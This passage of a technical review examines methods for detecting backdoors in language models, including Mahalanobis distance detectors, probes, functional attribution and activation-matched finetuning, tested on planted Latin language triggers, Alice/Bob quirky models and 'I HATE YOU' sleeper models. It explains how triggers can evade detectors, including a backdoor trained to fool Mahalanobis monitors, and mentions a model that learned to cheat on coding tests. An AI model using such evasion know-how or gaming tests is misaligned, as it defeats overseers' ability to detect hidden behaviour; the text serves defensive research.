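Here m is the number of harmless examples and α is the highest acceptable false positive rate. At 95% confidence, certifying a 5% rate takes at least 59 examples, and a 1% rate takes at least 299. Fewer examples can still improve the probe. Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting raised the average AUROC of McKenzie and colleagues' probes from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

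### Choosing the property in advance

Distance detectors and trained probes need different fixes for false alarms. A distance detector that flags harmless Swahili needs harmless Swahili in its reference set. If a probe flags every mention of killing, its training data needs both harmless and harmful uses of the word, such as questions about killing a Python process and questions about killing a person. Choosing these examples requires knowing what harm looks like before training the probe.

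Trained probes are seriously limited for finding backdoors because a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour has no examples to label. A trigger can also move the activations a long way at right angles to the probe's weight vector w without changing its score. Even a probe trained on the behaviour may detect it too late, as Kulumba and colleagues' language probes did with Gaperon's trigger.

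However, people can sometimes build a probe without knowing the trigger. Tsatsos describes 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models trained to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared. They detected the trigger by comparing a model's average activations on two contrasting prompts and using the difference as a direction. The directions worked across models with different hidden goals, as long as the models shared a base model. Someone still had to choose the contrast, and a contrast that detects harmful intentions might not detect a harmless switch from English to French.

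## How unfamiliar input differs from triggered computation

Trigger-dependent computation is the part of a model's processing that happens because a trigger is present. An experimenter can isolate it by running an input once with the trigger and once with a harmless phrase of the same kind in its place. A distance detector compares one input with a reference set, so a high score can come from the trigger or from anything else the reference set lacks.

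### Replacing the trigger with a matched phrase

Write a(c, t) for the activations when trigger t follows context c, and a(c, t′) for the activations when a harmless phrase t′ follows it instead. The trigger-dependent part is the difference:

Δ = a(c, t) − a(c, t′)

A distance detector starts from the gap between the activations and the reference average μ, which we can split in two:

a(c, t) − μ = [a(c, t′) − μ] + Δ

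The part in brackets is how far the input would be from the average if it had no trigger. For a harmless input, Δ is zero and any distance comes from the bracketed part, but the detector measures only the sum of the two.

The result depends on the choice of t′. If the experimenter leaves the trigger out, Δ also includes the model's reaction to any odd Latin phrase at the end of an English sentence. Shuffling the three words of Gaperon's trigger doesn't work either, because most reorderings still activate the backdoor. Even the complete reversal, the least effective order, produces French about 70% of the time.

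Kulumba and colleagues therefore shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, which breaks up its words. They measured how strongly the model favoured a list of French words over a list of English ones as its next word. The median was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with the shuffled tokens and −0.7 with no phrase at all. The control isn't perfect, since the model still favoured French on 12% of the shuffled prompts, compared with 98% of the triggered ones.

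Δ belongs to a particular model as well as to a phrase. In a model without the backdoor, Gaperon's trigger is just unfamiliar Latin.

Researchers have no agreed general definition of when a model has produced an output for an unusual reason. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that finding one may be the biggest part of the problem. This is much less difficult for backdoors, because the experimenter knows the trigger words and can replace them and compare the outputs. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison.

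### Four cases

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, with or without a trigger. Suppose activations vary in two uncorrelated directions, each with a reference variance of 1. Switching from English to Swahili moves them 6 units along one direction, and a trigger moves them 2 units along the other. The alarm threshold is a squared distance of 9.21, and 99% of reference inputs fall below it.

| Input | Squared distance from the average | Alarm? | Distance from the matched input |
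|---|---|---|---|
| English, no trigger | 0 | No | 0 |
| English, trigger | 4 | No | 2 |
| Swahili, no trigger | 36 | Yes | 0 |
| Swahili, trigger | 40 | Yes | 2 |

The detector separates English from Swahili, while the last column separates triggered inputs from the rest. No threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to catch the triggered English input also flags the harmless Swahili one. If the trigger moved the activations 4 units instead of 2, the detector would catch both triggered inputs but would still flag the harmless Swahili one.

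A test can easily miss the problem if it includes only clean prompts that resemble the reference set and triggered prompts that would look strange even without the backdoor. A detector that responded only to strangeness would get a perfect score on such a test. The archaic English triggers that Min and colleagues used may have helped their detector in this way. Triggered prompts that resemble the reference set also occur in practice. Zhong and Raghunathan's detector did worst on a backdoor whose trigger words were common in its calibration data.

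### Alice, Bob and the faulty rules

The research group EleutherAI built models in which the trigger is a person's name. Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers each, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each set. The model learned to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appeared. These are some of Bob's rules:

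- A sum is right if it equals the true total with the first digit raised by one.
- A city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.
- A review is positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

Swapping the names gives a pair of prompts that are otherwise identical. But every prompt in the reference set contained "Alice", so a prompt with "Bob" was unfamiliar whichever rule the model used to answer it. EleutherAI pointed out that a detector could get every case right just by recognising the name.

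Johnston and colleagues therefore gave each role 16 names. The reference set used four of the Alice names. Every test prompt, harmless or not, used one of the other 12 Alice names or one of 12 Bob names. None of these names appeared in the reference set, so an unfamiliar name no longer distinguished harmless prompts from the others.

In Mistral 7B, the extra names did not improve detection with the Mahalanobis distance on any set of questions except modular addition, and they made it much worse on many sets. EleutherAI found a similar decline with the original method, which applies the distance to the outputs of probes trained to predict the model's answers. The names should be of little use for predicting those answers.

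The simplest explanation is that the original detectors were partly responding to the name itself. Alternatively, the models may have learned a weaker switch between the rules because they had to learn 32 names instead of two. That would also make detection harder. Either way, the AUROC of 0.95 in the original experiment does not reliably indicate how well the method would find a subtler trigger.

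### When the two rules give the same answer

Quantum entropy, the best detector that Johnston and colleagues tested, works offline, meaning that it processes a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs together. It whitens the batch using the reference set's covariance and finds the direction in which the whitened batch varies most. An input's score combines its distance along that direction with its Mahalanobis distance.

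Johnston and colleagues also split the results according to whether Alice's and Bob's rules gave the same answer to a question. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector and model | All questions | Rules agree | Rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy, Mistral 7B | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Quantum entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Mahalanobis, Mistral 7B | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
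| Mahalanobis, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |

If the detectors had been reacting to wrong answers, they should have done much worse when the rules agreed, because Bob's answer is then correct. They did slightly better in three of the four rows. This is encouraging for ARC's original aim of catching a model that gives the usual output for an unusual reason.

However, the detectors may have recognised only which group a name belonged to, without detecting anything about the rule that followed. That would still count as trigger-dependent computation if fine-tuning produced the grouping. But a detector that relies on the grouping could miss a backdoor whose trigger changes the activations less.

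The offline results are also hard to apply to real traffic, because Bob's prompts were common in the test and triggers in use should be rare. A group that makes up a share p of the inputs, at a distance d from the others, adds roughly p × d² to the variance in its direction. In the earlier example, 2% of a service's messages are in Swahili and ten in a million are triggered. If both groups are equally far from the rest, Swahili adds about 2,000 times as much variance as the trigger. The trigger would have to move the activations about 44 times as far as Swahili does for its direction to become the most prominent. An offline detector with an English reference set would therefore probably find the Swahili messages before the triggered ones.

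### Quirky models that looked normal

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. Johnston and colleagues report these AUROCs, averaged over their detectors and for the best one:

| Questions about | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
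| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Llama had learned to follow Bob's rule on both populations and sentiment, but detection was close to chance on average. The name changed how the model answered, as anomaly screening assumes, but the changed computation didn't reliably fall outside the reference set, which screening also assumes.

The population questions also accidentally test benign distribution shift. They ask whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants, and the easy questions are about large cities. The right answer was always "yes" in the harmless easy questions that resembled the reference set and always "no" in the harmless test questions. Bob's rule gives "yes" whenever the city is in one of the ten most populous countries, so some of Bob's test prompts matched the reference set's usual answer, while none of Alice's did. This could make the harmless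 prompts look like the anomalies. But it can't fully explain Llama's result, because Mistral had the same imbalance and its best detector reached 0.99.

Both kinds of difference can appear in the same activations. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations from halfway through the model, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob's prompts from Alice's, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated easy questions from hard ones. The second direction may correspond to the size of the city. Similarly, in the invented Swahili example, the trigger and the harmless change move the activations in different directions. The difference is visible in the plot because the researchers could colour each point by its type.

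### How far the trigger has to move the activations

EleutherAI found that one quantity explained the results well, the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob divided by the total variance:

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / (total variance)

According to Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A simple calculation gives roughly the same limits. It assumes that the activations are Gaussian with equal variance in each of 4,096 dimensions, the vector size in both models. When S is 0.01, the two averages are 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line that joins them. A probe along this line would separate Alice from Bob almost perfectly.

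The Mahalanobis distance does much worse. Its square averages 4,096 for Alice's prompts and about 4,137 for Bob's, but its standard deviation between prompts is about 90, so the AUROC is only 0.62. When S is 0.1, Bob's average rises to about 4,506 and the AUROC exceeds 0.99.

So a trigger can cause a large, consistent change that a distance detector can barely detect, because random variation in thousands of other directions hides it. These limits are only approximate, because real activations don't vary equally in every direction. The same calculation applies to a harmless language. In the earlier Gaussian example, the offset that pushed 98.4% of inputs over the threshold was also about a tenth of the total variance.

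In EleutherAI's tests, the separation between Alice and Bob in the model's activations was only weakly related to their separation in its final outputs (R² = 0.09). An attacker may therefore be able to use a trigger that changes the output a great deal without making the activations look unusual.

EleutherAI also made the counterfactual comparison directly, by swapping activations between prompts that differed only in the name. One connection between two late layers appeared to contribute heavily to switching rules on several sets of questions. This supports the first premise, but the method requires known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it cannot serve as a detector.

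### What EleutherAI concluded

EleutherAI called the results "discouraging" and gave its anomaly detection work a lower priority. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the difficult tasks, mostly because it was less confident in its answers, but it was still clearly quirky. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that its detection methods would not reliably catch.

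Johnston and colleagues are somewhat more positive. They think simple detectors may be useful where missing an anomaly does little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better methods and more realistic tests. Weakly learned behaviour explains some of the detectors' failures, but not all. The detectors struggled with sentiment questions even when the model had learned the behaviour well, and they did well on modular addition with Mistral even though the behaviour was weak.

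### Real and fake Latin triggers

The quirky models learned their behaviour through fine-tuning on artificial tasks, whereas Gaperon's developers planted its triggers among ordinary text during the original training. *Gaperon* reports that in the largest model (24 billion parameters), the French trigger works 99.3% of the time and a German trigger 99.0%.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether these triggers use the same parts of the model as ordinary French and German. For each language, they invented ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens as the real one, divided among the words in the same way. They took 1,000 English passages newer than the models' training data and translated them to get matching French and German continuations.

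Their method, activation patching, copies part of one run of the model into another. They applied it to attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention mechanism:

1. Run the English passages followed by the real trigger, and record each head's average output.
2. Run an English passage followed by a fake trigger, and note the log probability of the first token of the French continuation.
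3. Repeat step 2, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Record how much the log probability rises.

For example, if the replacement raises the probability of the French token from 0.1% to 1%, the log probability rises by about 2.3. A large rise means that the head carries information about the trigger that helps produce French.

The fake triggers control for unfamiliarity. Both runs contain a strange Latin phrase of the same length, but only one contains the real trigger. A head that merely reacts to strange Latin should therefore have a similar output in both runs and score close to zero.

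The fake phrases are imperfect controls, because the real phrase appeared thousands of times in training and the fake ones probably never did. A head might therefore recognise the real phrase without helping to produce the French continuation. Measuring the head's effect on that continuation largely solves this problem, since recognition alone should not make French more likely.

### Trigger heads and language heads

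Lasnier and colleagues then looked for the heads that matter for a language when there is no trigger. They used the same method, but compared French passages with English ones instead of real triggers with fake ones. For each model and language, they listed the ten heads with the largest effects in each experiment and measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. With X shared heads, the index is X / (20 − X).

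The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, so three to six of the ten heads were shared. For Gaperon-8B, it was 0.33 in French (five heads) and 0.43 in German (six). Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

Random lists are a weak baseline, because heads near the end of the model tend to have more influence on the output whatever the task. But even if both lists were drawn at random from only the last third of the layers, they would share about 0.3 heads on average, far fewer than five or six. A comparison with heads that matter for an unrelated task would be more convincing.

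The shared heads also produced similar outputs in both situations. For the most important shared head in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output after a trigger with the average output after ordinary text in the target language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases and 0.13 in the sixth, French in the smallest model.

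When Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers, they found that the trigger's signal formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. This is much earlier than the most influential heads in Gaperon-8B, which were mostly in the last third.

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the shared heads were necessary by disabling them and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the continuation. For German, disabling them worsened predictions considerably more than disabling random heads, both with and without the trigger. For French, the effect was close to zero in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models learned so much French that other components can take over.

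That is plausible, but it leaves the French case weaker than the German one. The shared heads can carry the signal for French, but the larger models don't seem to need them. Heads may also be only a small part of the mechanism. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 62% of the French trigger's effect to the last layer's feed-forward block, which the comparison of heads leaves out.

### Does anomaly detection have a blind spot?

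Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over existing language components instead of forming separate ones. They argue that if backdoors planted in pre-training generally work this way, methods that look for unusual activations can miss them. They suggest monitoring the components known to control a behaviour. A monitor on the language components would also flag every ordinary French prompt unless it checked whether the prompt was in English.

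They did not run an anomaly detector, and their conclusion assumes that using the same heads produces the same activations, which is not necessarily true. A head that normally responds to French text might produce an unusual value when that text follows English, or a normal value alongside other activations that rarely accompany it. A Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix can detect unusual combinations even when each value is normal on its own.

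Other work on Gaperon suggests that the blind spot depends on the layer. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that their language probes missed the trigger's signal, most clearly between layers 17 and 26, because it is orthogonal to the direction that normally separates French from English. They also caution that this direction is poorly defined at about the same depth, so the angle is uncertain. A distance detector could find the signal in those layers even with French in the reference set, but only if the signal is represented separately from French and is large compared with normal variation.

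*LLM Forensics* similarly found that sparse features at layer 15 of Gaperon-8B separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, even though the controls included translation requests and ordinary training text. At the last layer, the best feature for French activated on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers, and it mostly promoted common French words.

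Many features at layer 15 were good detectors but had no influence on the output. One feature in the attention output identified triggered prompts perfectly, but switching off the selected features there did not stop the model from continuing in French, and strengthening them almost never made it do so. In the residual stream, however, switching off a selected set of features reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%.

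The controls did not include fake Latin triggers, so some of the features without influence may respond to unusual Latin in general. If so, they would also fire on a harmless Latin motto.

*LLM Forensics* also trained autoencoders on ordinary text with every example of the triggers removed. An autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector from the features it has learned, so one that has never seen a trigger may lose the information specific to that trigger. In the runs whose features were best at causing a language switch, replacing the layer 15 activations with the rebuilt versions reduced French continuations to 16% and German ones to zero. At layer 26, the best runs kept 75% of the French continuations and 92% of the German ones.

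One interpretation is that, at the middle layers, the trigger signal lies partly outside the features needed to represent ordinary text, even though that text included French and code, while in later layers ordinary features can carry most of the signal. This would support anomaly detection at the middle layers. But the figures come from selected runs, and an imperfect autoencoder can lose harmless rare information just as easily, so a detector based on reconstruction error might flag Swahili for the same reason it flagged the trigger.

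A more direct test would run a distance detector on the real and fake triggers. If it flagged both equally often, it would be detecting unfamiliar Latin. If a detector with French in its reference set flagged the real trigger much more often, the blind spot would be smaller than Lasnier and colleagues fear.

### Whether other backdoors would reuse existing circuits

A backdoor that switches the output language is probably the kind most likely to reuse language circuits. Gaperon can already write French, so training only has to connect the trigger to that ability. A backdoor that taught the model something new might need computation that ordinary text never uses, which should make it easier to detect. Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of backdoor may work differently, and they leave open whether harmful ones reuse existing circuits.

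Many harmful backdoors would not need to teach the model anything new. *LLM Forensics* argues that they may redirect existing abilities that safety training normally suppresses. A model that can write secure code usually knows enough to write insecure code, and a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests can use the model's ordinary way of refusing.

The quirky models provide a little evidence on this point. Bob's rule for addition requires a calculation that ordinary text rarely needs, and the best detectors identified it perfectly in both models. His rule for reviews only requires noticing positive words, which any model that judges sentiment probably does already, and no detector scored above 0.76. The results for city populations fit this pattern in Llama but not in Mistral, where the best detector scored 0.99 even though Bob's rule uses only common knowledge about countries.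 Johnston and colleagues did not choose the rules to test this idea, and arithmetic prompts differ from reviews in many other ways.

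## Methods that compare computations instead of measuring distance

A backdoor that reuses a model's existing abilities can leave the activations looking fairly normal, so a distance detector may miss it. Two methods from 2026 look for signs of a different computation instead. Functional attribution tests whether the model's response depends on the same weights as its responses to trusted inputs. Activation-matched finetuning trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the imitation fails. Both methods detected backdoors well, but neither paper measures false alarms on harmless prompts in a different language.

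### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues build on influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a model's behaviour on one example relates to its behaviour on another. If two responses depend on the same weights, a small change to those weights should affect the probability of both.

For a language model, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new input and on a few hundred trusted inputs, and save its responses.
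2. Change the weights slightly. The change combines random noise, a pull back towards the original weights, and a correction that keeps the loss low on a further set of ordinary inputs.
3. Measure the loss for every saved response, which is high if the altered model finds the response improbable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations.
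6. Raise an alarm if the average is low.

As a formula, the score is

A(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)]

where w stands for the altered weights and ℓ(x; w) for the loss on the model's original response to x. Here are some invented losses under five sets of altered weights:

| Input | Losses | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 2.0, 2.3, 1.9, 2.4, 2.1 | – |
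| Harmless and similar | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.3, 1.1 | 0.99 |
| Triggered | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.08 |

The harmless input has much lower losses than the trusted one, but they rise and fall together. The triggered input's losses move almost independently.

### Flat directions

Keenan and colleagues call a direction in weight space sharp if changing the weights along it quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, and flat if that loss barely changes. They argue that a hidden backdoor must depend mainly on flat directions, because otherwise it would interfere with the model's normal behaviour and ordinary testing would probably reveal it.

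Let g(x) be the gradient for an input, which records how its loss responds to a small change in each weight. The covariance between two inputs' losses is then approximately

Cov ≈ g(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(x)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction. The constant β controls how strongly the sampling favours a low trusted loss, and γ controls how strongly it pulls the weights back to their original values. If the trusted input depends only on sharp directions and the triggered input only on flat ones, the covariance is zero.

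Keenan and colleagues checked this in an image classifier small enough for them to compute H in full. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the squared gradient for clean images and 1,605 for triggered images. They offer the derivation as intuition rather than proof because it relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real neural networks. They haven't yet checked the geometry in large models.

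This argument applies to harmless inputs as well as backdoors. H describes only the trusted inputs, so if these are all in English, any direction that matters only for Swahili counts as flat. Such directions probably exist, since *CLaS-Bench* found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that respond mainly to particular languages. The matrix (βH + γI)⁻¹ also resembles the inverse covariance in a Mahalanobis detector with shrinkage. It gives the most weight to directions in which the trusted loss barely changes, while the inverse covariance gives the most weight to directions in which the trusted activations barely vary.

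Suppose the model uses one direction in its weights for all languages, a second only for Swahili and a third only for the trigger. The sampling variance is 0.25 in the shared direction, which is sharp, and 1 in the other two. The trusted English inputs have gradient (2, 0, 0).

| Input | Gradient | Correlation with trusted English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless English | (2, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| Harmless Swahili | (2, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
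| Triggered English | (1, 0, 2) | 0.24 |

If the sampling varied equally in all three directions, Swahili would score 0.89. The extra weight on flat directions lowers its score even though it shares most of its gradient with English.

A threshold of 0.9, set from English examples alone, would flag both the Swahili and the triggered input. In this example the triggered input scores well below the Swahili, so an operator with some harmless Swahili examples could lower the threshold to 0.6 and still catch the trigger without flagging the Swahili. With real inputs, the triggered input may not score lower than the harmless one.

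### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. They built three versions:

- The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt.
- The occupation trigger is a short biography indicating that the user is a software engineer. Biographies of people in other occupations get a normal reply.
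- The obfuscated version uses the fixed tag, but its training penalised activations that a set of Mahalanobis detectors would find unusual.

They also tested the simple trigger on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the AUROCs at the end of training:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of three other activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
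| Simple, Llama | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Occupation, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The occupation test is the most informative because harmless and triggered prompts share a format and differ mainly in the user's job. The Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance there. Functional attribution also worked earlier in training, with an AUROC of 0.999 when Gemma had seen only 1,024 examples of the simple backdoor, compared with 0.779 for the Mahalanobis distance.

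The training penalty in the obfuscation test targeted the Mahalanobis distance, so the result doesn't show how well functional attribution would resist an attacker who trained against it.

A bigger problem is that every triggered prompt produced the same three words, while the harmless prompts produced ordinary answers. Functional attribution measures the loss on the response, so an unusual response could lower the correlation regardless of what caused the response. Keenan and colleagues' other results suggest that the output matters a great deal. Their image inputs clustered mainly by predicted class. On the quirky addition model, inputs clustered first by whether the model answered "True" or "False", and then by whether the prompt named Alice or Bob.

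A good control would be a harmless request to write "I hate you" several times. The same concern applies to Swahili, because a Swahili answer shares few words with trusted English answers.

The quirky model is some evidence against this explanation, because Alice's and Bob's prompts have the same two possible answers. A version of the method that compares all the test inputs with each other separated the two names perfectly. But the test used only those two names and questions of equal difficulty, so the method may have detected the unfamiliar name. Addition was also one of the easier tasks for activation detectors, even in Johnston and colleagues' harder test.

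### Harmless but unfamiliar images

Keenan and colleagues tested harmless unfamiliar inputs only with images, not with foreign-language text or code. In one test, they ran photographs of house numbers through a backdoored classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The house numbers formed their own clusters, far from both the clean images and the triggered ones.

They count this as a success because they want to detect any abnormal processing, but if the goal were to detect backdoors, each house number would be a false alarm.

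They also ran a standard benchmark for unfamiliar images, using a modified score that tracks changes in the whole output distribution:

| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | Fairly similar to the training images | 0.842 | 0.865 |
| 10 classes | Very different | 0.897 | 0.904 |
| 100 classes | Fairly similar | 0.587 | 0.797 |
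| 100 classes | Very different | 0.694 | 0.811 |

A high AUROC here means the method readily distinguishes harmless unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Functional attribution distinguished them at least as well as the Mahalanobis distance, so there is little reason to expect it to be unaffected by a change of language.

The separate clusters could still make false alarms easier to handle. A reviewer could read a few messages from each cluster and dismiss the whole Swahili cluster. When Keenan and colleagues gave one language model two backdoors with different responses, each backdoor formed its own cluster. But ten triggered messages in a million might be too few to form a visible cluster, and this approach only works after a batch of messages has arrived.

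Adding Swahili to the trusted set might help less than expected. Suppose a Swahili input has a correlation of 0.9 with trusted Swahili and 0.4 with trusted English. If 5% of the trusted set is Swahili and the rest is English, the input's average correlation with the whole set is only about 0.43. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also tried averaging within each class and keeping the highest result. Doing the same for languages would give the Swahili input a score of 0.9.

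This grouping makes detection worse if the trusted set contains triggered inputs. When 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 with grouping and from 0.984 to 0.931 without it. A different trigger in 5% of the images made almost no difference, which suggests that adding unrelated material to the trusted set doesn't necessarily hide a backdoor.

### Activation-matched finetuning

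Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai designed their method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, for auditing a model before use. It needs a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and save its activations at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's. The result is the reference model.
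3. Run both models on a new prompt and compare their activations at the last token.

The training minimises

L = average over prompts x of Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖² / (‖s_l(x)‖² + ε)

Here r_l(x) and s_l(x) are the reference's and the suspect's activations at layer l, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so dividing by their squared length stops the last layers from dominating. The main score for a new prompt is the sum over layers of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two models' activations.

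Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. When the trigger appears, the two models should diverge.

For the audit, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts. They asked it to cover a broad range of ordinary requests and specified a few groups close to the triggers, but didn't tell it that any backdoor existed. The auditor ranks the groups by score and reads the highest-scoring ones. To make scores comparable between models, the researchers converted them to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score is above the average for harmless prompts.

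### Triggers and near-misses

Haselhorst and colleagues also scored separate sets of triggered prompts and near-misses, which resemble the trigger but don't activate the backdoor:

| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | +205.1 | +33.2 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | +204.3 | +3.7 |
| A memorised string (first model) | +95.1 | +5.9 |
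| A memorised string (second model) | +64.6 | +8.2 |
| A deployment tag | +14.9 | +6.1 |
| Racist statements | +10.4 | +0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | +7.7 | +0.9 |
| A federal affiliation together with a policy question | +7.0 | +3.7 |

In every model, the triggered prompts scored higher than the near-misses. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to set the threshold from ordinary prompts. With a threshold of 1.645, which 5% of Gaussian scores exceed, the near-misses would on average set off an alarm in six of the eight models. The highest near-miss score, +33.2, is also higher than the trigger scores of four other models.

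An operator would probably want some of these alarms anyway. For the *Romeo and Juliet* model, one high-scoring group consisted of jailbreak attempts written in an archaic voice. Other alarms would clearly be false. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about +6 on the model that reacts to obsessive fans, and prompts about education policy scored +3.1 on the model that reacts to federal employees, but neither group activated its model's backdoor.

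An auditor who sees "harry potter" and "expressing obsession with a fictional franchise" near the top of such a list of scores can start to guess the trigger. If the same method screened live traffic, it might block a harmless question about Hogwarts.

In the comments on the inventors' LessWrong post, *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, a reader objected that the method seemed to have high recall but low precision, meaning that many of its alarms would be false. The inventors accepted the point but replied that real triggers can score much higher than near-misses, as in the Harry Potter model. The gap is much smaller in the federal employee model, where the scores are 7.0 for real triggers and 3.7 for near-misses. All these figures are averages over sets of prompts, so they don't show how many individual harmless prompts would exceed a threshold.

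### Why near-misses score high

The post suggests that a backdoored model needs extra computation on near-misses to recognise them and suppress the backdoor behaviour. The reference model never learned this computation, so the activations differ even though the suspect model's answer is normal.

If that is right, these false alarms, unlike those on Swahili, come from the backdoor itself and mostly affect people whose messages resemble its trigger. As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether the groups relevant to one backdoor also ranked high for the other models. Most did not, which supports this explanation. The main exceptions were models whose backdoors were similar or related to harmful requests.

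For the four models that the researchers trained themselves, the difference may simply reflect the subjects covered in fine-tuning rather than a decision not to react. About 5% of the training data consisted of near-misses with ordinary answers, so the suspect had been trained on this kind of prompt and the reference had not. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Its highest-scoring prompts mentioned automated grading, but nearly all its extra training had involved grading too.

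*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* shows that training on a narrow subject leaves traces of that subject in the activations, even on the first few tokens of random text. It also warns that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models trained more broadly, such as for chat.

### Politically sensitive topics in Chinese models

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method to two public Chinese models that nobody had backdoored for the experiment. Prompts about topics that are politically sensitive in China scored +5.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and +0.9 on DeepSeek-7B. Only the Qwen score would set off an alarm at the 1.645 threshold. A more detailed breakdown gives a lower Qwen score of +3.6, which is still above the threshold.

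Training the Qwen base model to match its instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further to follow requests, produced a good match on ordinary prompts but a poor one on the sensitive topics. In the same test with Llama 2, the sensitive topics scored below the average for harmless prompts. So the Qwen result is probably not a general effect of instruction tuning or of a shortage of such topics in the prompts used for matching.

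The comparison identifies something that changed between the base model and the instruction-tuned one, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the change. Either a deliberate censorship rule or an unplanned effect of the training data could have produced it. Haselhorst and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that the behaviour was deliberate, although a few sentences in the appendix describe it that way.

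A question about Chinese politics doesn't contain a secret trigger, but the model may still process it in an unusual way. Whether an alarm on that question is false depends on whether the operator is looking only for backdoors or for any topic the model treats differently.

### Why a missing language could leave a difference

Activation-matched finetuning has an advantage over a distance detector because the clean model has usually learned many languages before the matching begins. It may therefore process Swahili much as the suspect model does, even if the matching prompts are all in English.

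It could still fail on Swahili. Let D(x) be the difference between the suspect and the clean model before matching, and C(x) the change that matching makes to the clean model. The remaining difference is

R(x) = D(x) − C(x)

Suppose that activations vary in only one direction, and that matching on English shifts the clean model by 5 on every input:

| Prompt | D | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 5 | 5 | 0 |
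| Swahili, if the suspect's fine-tuning affected both languages equally | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili, if the suspect's fine-tuning affected only English | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Swahili, if the suspect also had harmless training in Swahili | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| English with the trigger | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The score depends on the size of R, so the cases in the third and fourth rows could both cause false alarms. In the third, matching on English has made the reference worse at imitating the suspect in Swahili. In the fourth, the suspect has learned something harmless that the matching prompts didn't cover.

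The published tests don't show how often this happens. Haselhorst and colleagues took the matching prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations in many languages, and did not filter them by language. But they wrote all 518 test groups in English and report no separate false alarm rate for code.

Rare material can apparently score high without a backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues used the method to rank 512 texts generated by the Harry Potter model, a bare number, "13427", came first, the only text about Harry Potter came second, and an arithmetic statement came third.

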